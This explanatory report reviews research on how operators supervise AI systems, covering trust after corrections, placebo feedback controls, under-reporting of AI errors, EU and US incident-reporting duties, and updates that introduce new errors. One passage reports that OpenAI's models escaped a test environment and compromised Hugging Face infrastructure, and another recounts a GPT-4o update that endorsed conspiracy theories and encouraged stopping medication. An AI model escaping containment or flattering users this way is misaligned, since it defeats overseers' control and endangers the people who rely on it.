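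Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on from a visible failure, either by changing the code themselves or by having the agent correct it. If they had concluded that the agent had learned from the failure, we'd expect them to be less careful with the next task. The results show no sign of this. But the next task was a different problem, and a belief that the agent had learned would matter most when the same kind of error could recur.

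### What makes people check less

Believing that an AI learns is only one reason an operator might check it less. In principle, researchers could distinguish this reason from others by looking at when checking decreases.

| Cause | When checking should fall | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in learning | After a correction, even without better results | No direct measurement |
| Good track record | After a run of good results, whether or not anyone made a correction | Tesla interviews; silent-defect experiment |
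| Fatigue | Late in a session, with recovery after a break | Anthropic's test with dangerous commands |
| Workload | When a deadline or other work competes for attention | Interviews with AI users and developers |

The evidence is best for track record, and includes the older flight-simulation experiments, which varied the automation's reliability directly. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one AI user described examining a system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. The operator in the invoice example is different because they stop checking even though the agent's error rate is still 5%.

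The effect of fatigue is harder to separate from the effect of the agent's track record. By the time Anthropic's testers had answered 50 permission requests, they were probably bored or tired, but they had also seen 50 requests without an obvious problem. Either could explain why so few refused the dangerous command. A break halfway through the session would have helped to separate the two, because it would have relieved tiredness without changing the agent's record.

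A heavy workload can leave too little time for checking. Another of the AI users said they paid less attention when rushing and accepted lower quality to get the job done. People also stop monitoring when they have very little to do. In the Tesla interviews, 73 drivers said Autopilot reduced their mental or physical workload. Drivers became complacent with Autopilot but not with FSD Beta, which was more demanding.

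*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) builds some of these influences into a formal model. The model predicts that when a task doesn't force people to check, they will check less as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and more if they are confident in their ability to evaluate evidence. But it assumes that people always find out whether the assistant was right. An operator who has stopped checking usually doesn't find out, so a mistaken belief would last longer at work than in the model.

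Some people verify a system's output out of habit, whatever they think of the system. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 68% said they always verified factual content and 48% said the same of work-related output. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot's responses but always checked them. If these reports are accurate, believing that a chatbot learns might not much change how people check its output. The survey also received 68 comments asking for chatbots to remember a correction and not repeat the mistake, so the people who wrote them presumably don't think their chatbots already do this.

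No study described here isolates how believing that a system learns affects how much people check it. Reich and colleagues varied what people heard about an algorithm's ability to learn, but they measured whether people used the algorithm, not how closely they monitored it. The Tesla and developer interviews show that people change how they supervise automation as they gain experience, but they don't show that beliefs about the system's learning cause the change.

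The direct test outlined earlier for delegation, in which only half the operators are told that the agent has learned from its mistake, would also work for monitoring. Researchers would need to record how often people looked for errors as well as how often they found them, because most of the people who missed a defect in the silent-defect experiment had been checking.

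## How giving feedback changes trust in the system

Correcting a system's error may change how much an operator trusts it, even if the system stays the same. A developer who has just told an agent to delete its debug files might trust it more because they had a say in how it works, or less because they had to spend time dealing with its mistake. Researchers have found some support for both effects.

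### Fixing boxes and choosing words

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 American crowd workers to review 90 images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and deliberately made mistakes in 18 of the images. About half of the participants only marked each result as right or wrong. The others fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them the system would use these corrections to update itself after each round of 30 images. A 45-second pause between rounds made the story more believable.

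Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest, regardless of any corrections they made. Whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who made none. The effect was modest: making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

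The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable, because participants could confirm a correct result quickly but had to work on a wrong one. Participants may also have found this work annoying. But the people who fixed boxes were also the only ones who had heard that the system was learning, so either the fixing or what they had heard could have lowered their trust.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), the same three researchers, from the University of Florida and Northeastern University, reported three experiments with a system that stayed 80% accurate and never learned. The first experiment separated these two explanations. In it, 107 crowd workers did the face task again, some fixing the boxes and others only marking results as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people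 that the system would update itself from their responses and others that the responses were only for quality control.

Hearing that the system was learning had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. This seems to conflict with Reich and colleagues' finding that people use an algorithm more when they hear it can learn. But participants in the face task could see how often the system was wrong, and many only half believed that it was learning. When asked whether it used their feedback correctly, those who had heard about the updates answered 4.71 out of 7 on average. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a small effect.

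People who fixed the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time than people who only marked results. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust or in their estimates of the system's accuracy, though the accuracy result was borderline. Honeycutt and colleagues state in the paper's abstract that correcting objective errors lowered trust, but the significant result for trust comes from the 2020 study.

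The new experiment isn't an independent check on that study either, because two of its four groups use data from 2020. The researchers give no dates for the other two. Mixing old and new data probably didn't distort the main comparisons much, since each side of each comparison contains one old group and one new one.

In the second experiment, a simple classifier decided whether short passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The researchers had sabotaged it so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence for history. One group of the 144 crowd workers only reviewed the results, another corrected the topic, and a third corrected the topic and chose better words. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or perceived accuracy.

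All three groups thought the classifier became more accurate from round to round. The third experiment repeated the test with 94 computing students and varied the order of the passages, in case the later ones had happened to make the classifier look better. The students also thought the classifier had improved.

The people who only reviewed results had no reason to think the classifier was learning, since the researchers had told them that their responses were for later human review, but they still perceived an improvement. Operators might likewise get the impression that an unchanged system is improving, and those who have been correcting it could easily but wrongly conclude that it is learning from their corrections.

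### Why the results differ

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the feedback has a right answer. A face is either in the box or not, so fixing a box means correcting an obvious mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system to think as you do. People may also have grown more accepting of the classifier's reasoning as they read more of it, which would explain why the classifier seemed to improve.

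If this is right, a developer who keeps deleting an agent's debug files should come to think less of the agent, while one who keeps adjusting its writing style might not. But the researchers did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment. The text system also showed the reasons for its answers and the face system did not, so either subjectivity or the displayed reasons could explain the different results.

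Other studies have found benefits from letting people give feedback. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Their adjustments changed the forecasts immediately, whereas the participants who corrected boxes had only a promise about later rounds. *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019) reports that people understood a system better after correcting its reasoning, while repeated use without such feedback did not significantly improve their understanding. That system was designed to reflect the feedback in its later decisions.

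Researchers have also measured different things. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language software, cites an experiment in which people were most frustrated when they saw a system's explanations but could not respond to them. People can welcome the chance to correct a system and still think it less accurate afterwards.

Each of Honeycutt and colleagues' four experiments lasted under half an hour on average, and participants had to give feedback on every item. Operators work with a system for months and usually choose when to correct it. None of the experiments measured how closely people checked the system's work, so it is only a guess that an operator who trusts a system less after correcting it will check it more.

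### Controls that do nothing

A correction can feel effective even when it changes nothing. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), a study of how blind people deal with AI errors, describes a user who told Be My AI, an image-description app, that it had misread a phone extension. The app apologised. The user said they liked giving such feedback because "then as a user I have the power to improve it."

The best experiments on this feeling of control concern social media. *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results weren't what they expected, people often blamed themselves. An operator who did the same might keep rewording a correction without suspecting that the product never saves it.

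*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity. Others had a slider that looked the same but showed a random seventh of the feed at each position. The rest had no slider, though some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. Afterwards, everyone rated their satisfaction with the feed and how much control they felt over it.

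Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that someone would report feeling in control from 8% to 12%, though the range of plausible effects just included zero. The working slider did no better. Only about 30% of people given a slider used it, so on average the sliders made little difference to satisfaction. The largest gap in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point for a fake slider in the 2018 study.

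Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier slider may have been useful even when it didn't work as described. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones. In the 2025 experiment, people could scroll to see more posts.

The design also helps show why a fake control might work. Having a slider without using it did not make people more satisfied, and neither did clicking the swap button or seeing the posts in random order. The remaining explanation is that people who used the slider expected it to improve the feed and so judged it more favorably. However, people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

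Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) give another reason to doubt that people easily feel in control when they aren't. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, they found that having a choice rarely made people expect a better outcome unless it improved their chances. So we shouldn't assume that a feedback button with no effect gives operators much false confidence. But Hsu and colleagues did not test controls with delayed or invisible effects. People can see at once what a slider does to a feed, whereas an operator who clicks "thumbs down" may never find out what happened.

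### What radiologists want in return

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts, mainly in Thailand, about software that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists had all used such software for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. They called a way to give feedback a "must-have".

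The radiologists were most bothered when the software kept making the same obvious mistakes, such as taking a nipple shadow or a heart-monitor lead for an abnormality. "If the AI keeps misreading the same obvious things, it feels unreliable," said one radiologist with 18 years' experience. They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong while reading the image, show where the error was and perhaps add a short comment. In return they expected the software to improve, and they wanted to keep an active role in how it was used.

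The AI experts hoped for more detail, including the type of error and its likely cause, because a bare "wrong" does little to help developers refine a model. The clicks in the Moscow mammography project had the same limitation. The experts also knew that busy doctors wouldn't use anything slow. One pointed out that a single extra click becomes 100 extra clicks for someone who does a task 100 times. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong suggest a one-click response with an optional comment. This would suit the radiologists, but most responses would probably still be clicks without comments.

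Over time, the radiologists had also discovered where the software tended to go wrong, and they rechecked those findings more carefully. This way of coping didn't depend on the software learning anything.

The interviewers had planned to ask about feedback, so the answers don't show that radiologists would have raised it themselves. Only 14 of the 266 quotations in the analysis were about feedback. The study also didn't test whether a feedback button changes how much radiologists trust the software or how well they catch its errors.

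Ordinary users seem to want much the same thing. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that the 152 who had submitted written feedback through the product mainly wanted to improve its performance. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020), a study of complaints about everyday apps, recommends that developers act on feedback and tell users when they have.

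### When people stop correcting

Operators who expect corrections to improve a system may give up if they see no improvement. In *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (UXmatters, 2026), the user-experience researcher Victor Yocco describes business users who override an AI system's recommendation but see the same one next time. After three or four rounds, they conclude that the system doesn't learn from them and stop correcting it. Yocco compares this to experiments in which dogs that could not escape electric shocks later failed to escape even when they could. Some users then keep private spreadsheets or check the output against their own notes, while others accept whatever the system produces.

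This is plausible, but the article doesn't report the number of interviews, a method or any data. Yocco draws on professional experience, so the article is better evidence that such users exist than that they are common.

Much of the other support for the idea that users stop giving feedback when a system ignores it is indirect. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats Kulesza and colleagues' design principle that a system should always honour feedback because users may otherwise stop giving it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a human team less after it ignored their input. But in their own 2020 experiment, people trusted the system no less when it got worse after their corrections than when it improved. Participants had to keep giving feedback, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have stopped.

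*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study by Apple researchers, found that people delayed or reduced their use of an assistant after unhelpful responses. Over a longer period, they also adjusted their requests to what the assistant could do. The study was observational and covered general use, not corrections.

Some operators keep giving feedback after the system ignores it, like the *MemoSync* developers who repeated their instructions. Developers in Tang and colleagues' logs also often objected again in the next session, but the logs don't record how many noticed an error and said nothing.

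Most people never give much feedback, so a lack of it doesn't prove that they have given up. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. That feedback could be as vague as "wrong".

A system can also annoy people by learning too readily. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 users of the Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people make. One man was happy with his in February but was thinking of removing it by August. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter's visit, and the thermostat had treated this as a lasting preference. An operator with a similar experience might stop correcting a system because it retains the corrections.

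When operators stop sending corrections, a deployer cannot easily tell why. The operators may have given up, they may believe that the system has learned, or the system may really have improved. Someone else could check a sample of the system's work to see whether it was still making errors, but the deployer would have to ask the operators whether they had stopped looking for errors or stopped reporting them.

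## Incident reporting

Suppose a radiologist notices that AI software missed a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. The radiologist can write the correct finding in the patient's record, click "disagree" next to the software's result, file an incident report with the hospital, or do all three. These responses go to different people, and only the incident report requires anyone to find out what went wrong.

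| What the operator does | Who receives it | What the recipient must do | Whether it protects other users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects the output | The system, if the product records the correction at all | Nothing | Only if the product saves the correction where other people's systems will read it |
| Clicks a feedback button | Usually the provider, sometimes a team at the deployer | Usually nothing | Only if someone acts on the click, perhaps months later |
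| Files an incident report | The deployer's safety staff, the provider or a regulator | Investigate | Once the investigation leads to a warning, a fix or a withdrawal |

An incident report can protect other patients long before anyone fixes the software. For example, the hospital could warn its radiologists the same afternoon to look for collapsed lungs themselves.

### When a correction seems to be enough

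People file incident reports partly to keep errors from recurring. An operator who thinks that correcting the AI has already prevented a repeat could therefore see a report as pointless, though none of the studies cited here tests this hypothesis.

Skipping the report would be a mistake even if the system had learned. The software may have missed collapsed lungs in earlier patients, whose X-rays someone should now recheck, and another hospital may run a separate copy that never received the correction. An operator who is sure that the system can't learn may also see no point in reporting its errors, although the report would go to people who can change or withdraw the system.

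If the hypothesis is right, operators who believe the AI learns should report fewer of the errors they can correct, such as a missed finding, but just as many of the errors they can't correct, such as a crash. Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to check this.

The closest evidence comes from *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025), which is based on interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe between April and June 2024. The difficulties recorded include lack of time, extra workload, poor data and little help from vendors, but not a belief that the software learns. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the interviewer asked about monitoring in general, not about what radiologists thought happened to their corrections.

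Several of the radiologists said it was hard to get everyone to record errors consistently, even with an agree/disagree button. One said, "Some people feel motivated to do that, some don't have time for it." Another objected that such a button isn't monitoring at all, because it depends on who clicks, and people tend to click when the software is wrong rather than when it is right. If so, the share of "disagree" clicks will overstate the software's error rate. The 20.8% disagreement rate in the Moscow mammography project may be too high for this reason.

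Ordinary departments may be even less consistent, because Chow and colleagues looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it. The interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company, already knew nine of the 16 participants. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring any AI at the time, mostly because their projects were still in early testing.

### What reaches the regulator

US law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain failures of medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. It found 943 reports for 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device.

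Babic and colleagues state that more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 reports and a home blood-glucose monitor for 275.

None of the reports gives the location of the event, and 73% don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for medical devices in general. This makes it hard to use the reports to find out whether professional operators are failing to report errors.

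Both headline figures appear somewhat too high, based on the counts in the same paper. The four most-reported product types account for 776 of the 943 reports (82%), and the field for health professionals is blank or marked "no information" in 610 (65%). The reports are still highly concentrated in a few product types and often incomplete.

The number of reports about a device doesn't show how safe it is. The database has only two reports about one platform for monitoring patients' heart rates, but in both cases the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A device may have more reports because its manufacturer reports more diligently or because people use it more often, which the database doesn't record. Many of the glucose-monitor reports described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip.

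### Failures that users never mention

Chatbot conversations give an idea of how many failures would go unrecorded if a provider relied on complaints. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines WildChat, the collection of conversations that O'Brien and colleagues searched for misconceptions. An AI model labelled 168,563 English conversations and judged that the chatbot had failed to meet the user's goal in 29,640 (18%). In 78% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

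Users may have noticed some of the 78% of failures without showing it. Almost two-thirds of all the conversations contained only one message from the user, who may have spotted the problem and left. In conversations with more than one user message, users gave no sign in 54.7% of failures. Some of them probably believed the wrong answer, since one of the most common patterns was a confident error that the user seemed to accept.

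Software development had a higher rate of visible failures than other uses. One likely reason is that code often fails obviously when someone runs it, whereas a wrong date in a summary can go unnoticed. Operators whose systems produce text may therefore flag fewer errors than developers do.

These users had no duty to report anything. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the chatbot they used, but people may be no more likely to mention the remaining ones. Potts and Sudhof had a more capable model review 1,044 of the failures. It attributed 91% at least partly to how the conversation went, such as when the chatbot answered instead of asking what the user meant. They estimate that 94% of those problems would persist with a better model, though this estimate also relies on an AI model's judgement.

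### Other reasons for missing reports

People also fail to report software problems when they have little reason to think the software learns. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records. Of the 398 who had experienced a safety incident with the software in the previous four weeks, 49.7% had not reported it through a formal channel, and 17.6% had told no one.

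So about 32% had told a colleague or supervisor about the problem but had not filed a report. They are unlikely to have skipped the report because they thought the record system had learned from the problem. Under 10% of the physicians invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not apply to Swiss physicians in general. But we should expect many problems with AI systems to go unreported even if no operator believes the systems learn.

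**Lack of time** has the most direct support among people who use AI at work. One of the radiologists pointed out that a main selling point of AI is that it reduces their workload, and that having to click a button for every image undermines this. Another had done monitoring work without pay or dedicated time. Time probably matters less for serious errors, since a doctor who won't click a button 30 times a day may still spend ten minutes reporting a collapsed lung that the AI missed.

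People who are unsure what to report, or to whom, may not report even serious errors. "We need to define what an AI adverse event is," said one radiologist, who also wanted a system for reporting such events to the vendor. The vendor of that radiologist's software had provided no way to give feedback. Doctors know where to report a bad reaction to a drug, but they may not know whether to report an AI error to the hospital's safety team, its IT department or the vendor. They may also file it under another heading. Schwappach and colleagues note that staff are likely to record a medication error caused by a confusing screen as a medication problem.

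Reporting forms often don't suit AI errors. The FDA sorts reports into deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and Babic and colleagues give an example that fits none of these. Suppose software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This may not be an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees only a few of those patients can't know that. Doctors may also ignore a useless tool without thinking to report it.

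The forms can also make reports misleading. Both deaths in the FDA sample involved people who used the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device caused neither. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. Unsuitable forms can explain why the database contains little about AI, but not why someone would fail to report a single obvious error, such as the missed collapsed lung.

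Fear of blame is a plausible reason for not reporting incidents, but there is less direct evidence for it with AI. An operator who let a system's error through would have to report their own lapse too. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They warn that voluntary reporting won't work if people expect a fine for what they disclose. The Swiss survey doesn't show how much this fear matters. Physicians who told a supervisor about an incident can't have been very afraid of that supervisor, but they may still have been wary of a formal record.

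**Failing to notice an error** makes reporting it impossible. In the silent-defect experiment described earlier, most participants who failed to fix a defect were still confident in their solution, so they would have had nothing to report. A mistaken belief that the AI learns could affect reporting more by leading operators to check less, and so miss errors, than by changing whether they report the errors they notice.

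When operators notice an error but don't report it, the best-supported explanations are lack of time and unclear duties. Believing that a correction has solved the problem could still lead an operator who is short of time to skip the report.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty to report serious incidents with *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in areas such as recruitment and medicine. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

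The provider is responsible for most of the reporting. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), a deployer must inform the provider "immediately", which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. The provider must report to the authorities once it knows of a possible serious incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. It can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Other rules cover most incidents with medical devices.

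The provider's duty, in Article 73 of the Act, formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it appears to have nothing to apply to yet because no system is legally high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties of their deployers until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

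Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reduce companies' fear of blame. The chapter containing the reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

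In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but argues that future ones may not be. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

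The EU has separate rules for reporting security problems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. An ordinary wrong answer from an AI system would not normally count as either.

The United States relies more on rules for particular industries, including medical devices and self-driving vehicles. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted California as the only US state that required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI. Its law, SB 53, enacted that September, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state government and creates a hotline for the public. Federal lawmakers and other states were then considering their own proposals.

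The US device rules and the AI Act would treat the missed collapsed lung differently if the radiologist caught it in time. Under the AI Act's definition, a serious incident must have led to harm, so this near miss probably wouldn't qualify. Under the US rules, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This duty doesn't depend on how likely a repeat is, so someone who accepts that the error was a malfunction can't use the belief that the software has learned as a reason not to report it.

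These duties fall on organisations, which can't report what they don't know about. If a radiologist corrects the error and tells nobody, the hospital and the manufacturer may not know it happened.

### Pooling individual reports

An error that looks like a one-off to each operator can form a clear pattern across many operators. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 X-rays and each radiologist reads 30 a day with the software. Each would see the fault about once every seven weeks and could easily think the software had learned from the last correction. Together, 200 radiologists would see it about 30 times a week. If they reported only one case in ten, the manufacturer would get three reports a week. Even if radiologists didn't send half of those reports because they thought the software had learned, the manufacturer would still get about six a month.

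In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose reporting systems where people who use or are affected by a particular AI system would describe their bad experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns and act when a pattern met certain conditions. The administrator could be the provider, a deployer or an outside body such as a regulator or a charity.

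One example is an AI scribe, which writes notes of medical appointments. A hospital could collect reports from its doctors and patients. Each doctor's report would include the scribe's text and a history of the doctor's edits. If the scribe kept making errors in notes about pregnancy complications, the hospital could inform the provider and give maternal health staff temporary rules for using it, which would give them some protection while the provider worked on a fix.

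ChatGPT users did something similar informally in April 2025. After an update to GPT-4o, they complained on social media that the model had encouraged users to stop taking medication and had agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. As Dai and colleagues point out, the complaints worked because the problem was severe, widespread and easy to share. Complaints about an AI scribe that sometimes leaves out a patient's allergy are unlikely to spread as widely.

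Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news events, such as a police department's use of banned facial-recognition software, rather than many people's experiences with one product. According to Wei and Heim, these databases also often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents and have little industry support. Some AI developers have no channel for users to report harm, and some reporting forms don't include a question about what happened.

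Who runs a reporting system also affects what people will report. Wei and Heim found that few systems support both learning from incidents and holding someone responsible for them, because the two aims call for different designs. US aviation separates these aims by having NASA run the voluntary reporting system of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. NASA can keep reporters anonymous and has no power to punish them. A hospital could similarly let radiologists report AI errors to someone other than their manager.

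Some radiology departments already have small systems of this kind. Radiologists save doubtful cases to a shared folder or scan a QR code to open a form. A colleague with time set aside reviews the cases, explains the causes to everyone and informs the vendor. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that people report more when they hear what came of their reports, and "otherwise it just fades off".

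Babic and colleagues want regulators to go beyond individual reports. Manufacturers would report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. They would also test whether similar patients get similar results. This could reveal the miscalibrated disease risk in the earlier example, which no single doctor could have reported.

A deployer can also find errors without anyone filing a report, by comparing the AI's outputs with finished work. One US radiologist described using software to extract the diagnosis from each written radiology report and list the cases where it differed from the AI's result. Such software would have flagged the error automatically when the radiologist wrote "collapsed lung" in the patient's record, whatever the radiologist believed about how the AI learns. But if the radiologist had also missed the collapsed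 lung, the two results would have matched and the software would not have listed the case.

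## Updates that operators do not expect

An operator who knows a system well can still misjudge it after the provider changes it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. A doctor uses an AI system that predicts which patients will be readmitted after discharge to decide whom to offer a place in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know about the new errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

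The operator's decisions may get worse even though the system has improved. She may also keep double-checking predictions for younger patients, which need less checking in the new version.

### What makes an update compatible

Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the person trusted the old version and it was right.

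A developer with thousands of customers can't track what each of them trusts. A stricter definition therefore ignores trust and requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. Few updates will manage this, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. But an update with a high score can still cause problems. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old version was right about 950 of them, and the new one is wrong about 20, all elderly patients whom the old version got right. The score is 930/950, or about 0.98, but all 20 errors are in the group she has stopped checking.

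### The experiment

To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI partner called Marvin. Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The worker could accept this answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

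The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so nobody could become good at judging them. But workers could learn when Marvin was likely to be wrong, because its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about blue squares and right about everything else.

Each worker saw 150 objects. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, and an update halfway through raised this to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on objects it used to get right. A third group got an update that left the pattern of errors unchanged.

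An incompatible update can reduce what a worker earns in the game. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 of 100 objects before the update, all of them blue squares. A worker who has learned this computes those 20 and accepts the other 80, earning $3.20. After the update, Marvin is wrong about 15 objects, all of them red circles.

| Marvin's errors | Earnings with the old habits | Earnings after learning the new pattern |
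| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 blue squares (no update) | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| 15 small blue squares (compatible) | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| 15 red circles (incompatible) | $0.20 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, a worker with the old habits still computes the 20 blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts 15 wrong answers. The worker earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted every answer would earn $1.00, which is $0.80 more than the worker with outdated beliefs.

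The actual results went the same way. Workers who got the more accurate but incompatible version did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their performance dropped after the update and later stabilised. Workers who got the compatible version did better.

Workers could recover because they saw the result of every decision. The full paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also found that simple, consistent error patterns are easier to learn. Operators seldom have either advantage, though they can often recognise a bad answer, which the game was designed to prevent workers from doing.

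A chess experiment suggests that people can take a while to adjust even to a drastic change in an AI. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed data from players who received advice from an AI over 30 rounds. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after round 20. These players chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the next five rounds, and only 32.8% in the last five. The moves they picked before seeing the advice showed no similar drop, so they could still play as well as before. An operator should find a plain loss of quality like this easier to notice than an improvement that brings new errors.

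### New errors in current models

Ordinary training doesn't prevent incompatible updates, because it rewards a new model for accuracy regardless of which cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The second classifier in each pair learned from 5,000 examples instead of 200 and was always more accurate, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The increase in training data was much larger than we'd expect in a typical product update, so these scores are probably unusually low.

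Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples that the old version got right

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much new errors count. In the tests, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but a high degree of it reduced accuracy more.

Updates to language models still commonly introduce new errors. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower than the older model's and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. On hard mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average but was reliably worse on 6.0% of the questions. On instruction following, it scored 1.9 points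 higher on average but was reliably worse on 8.3%.

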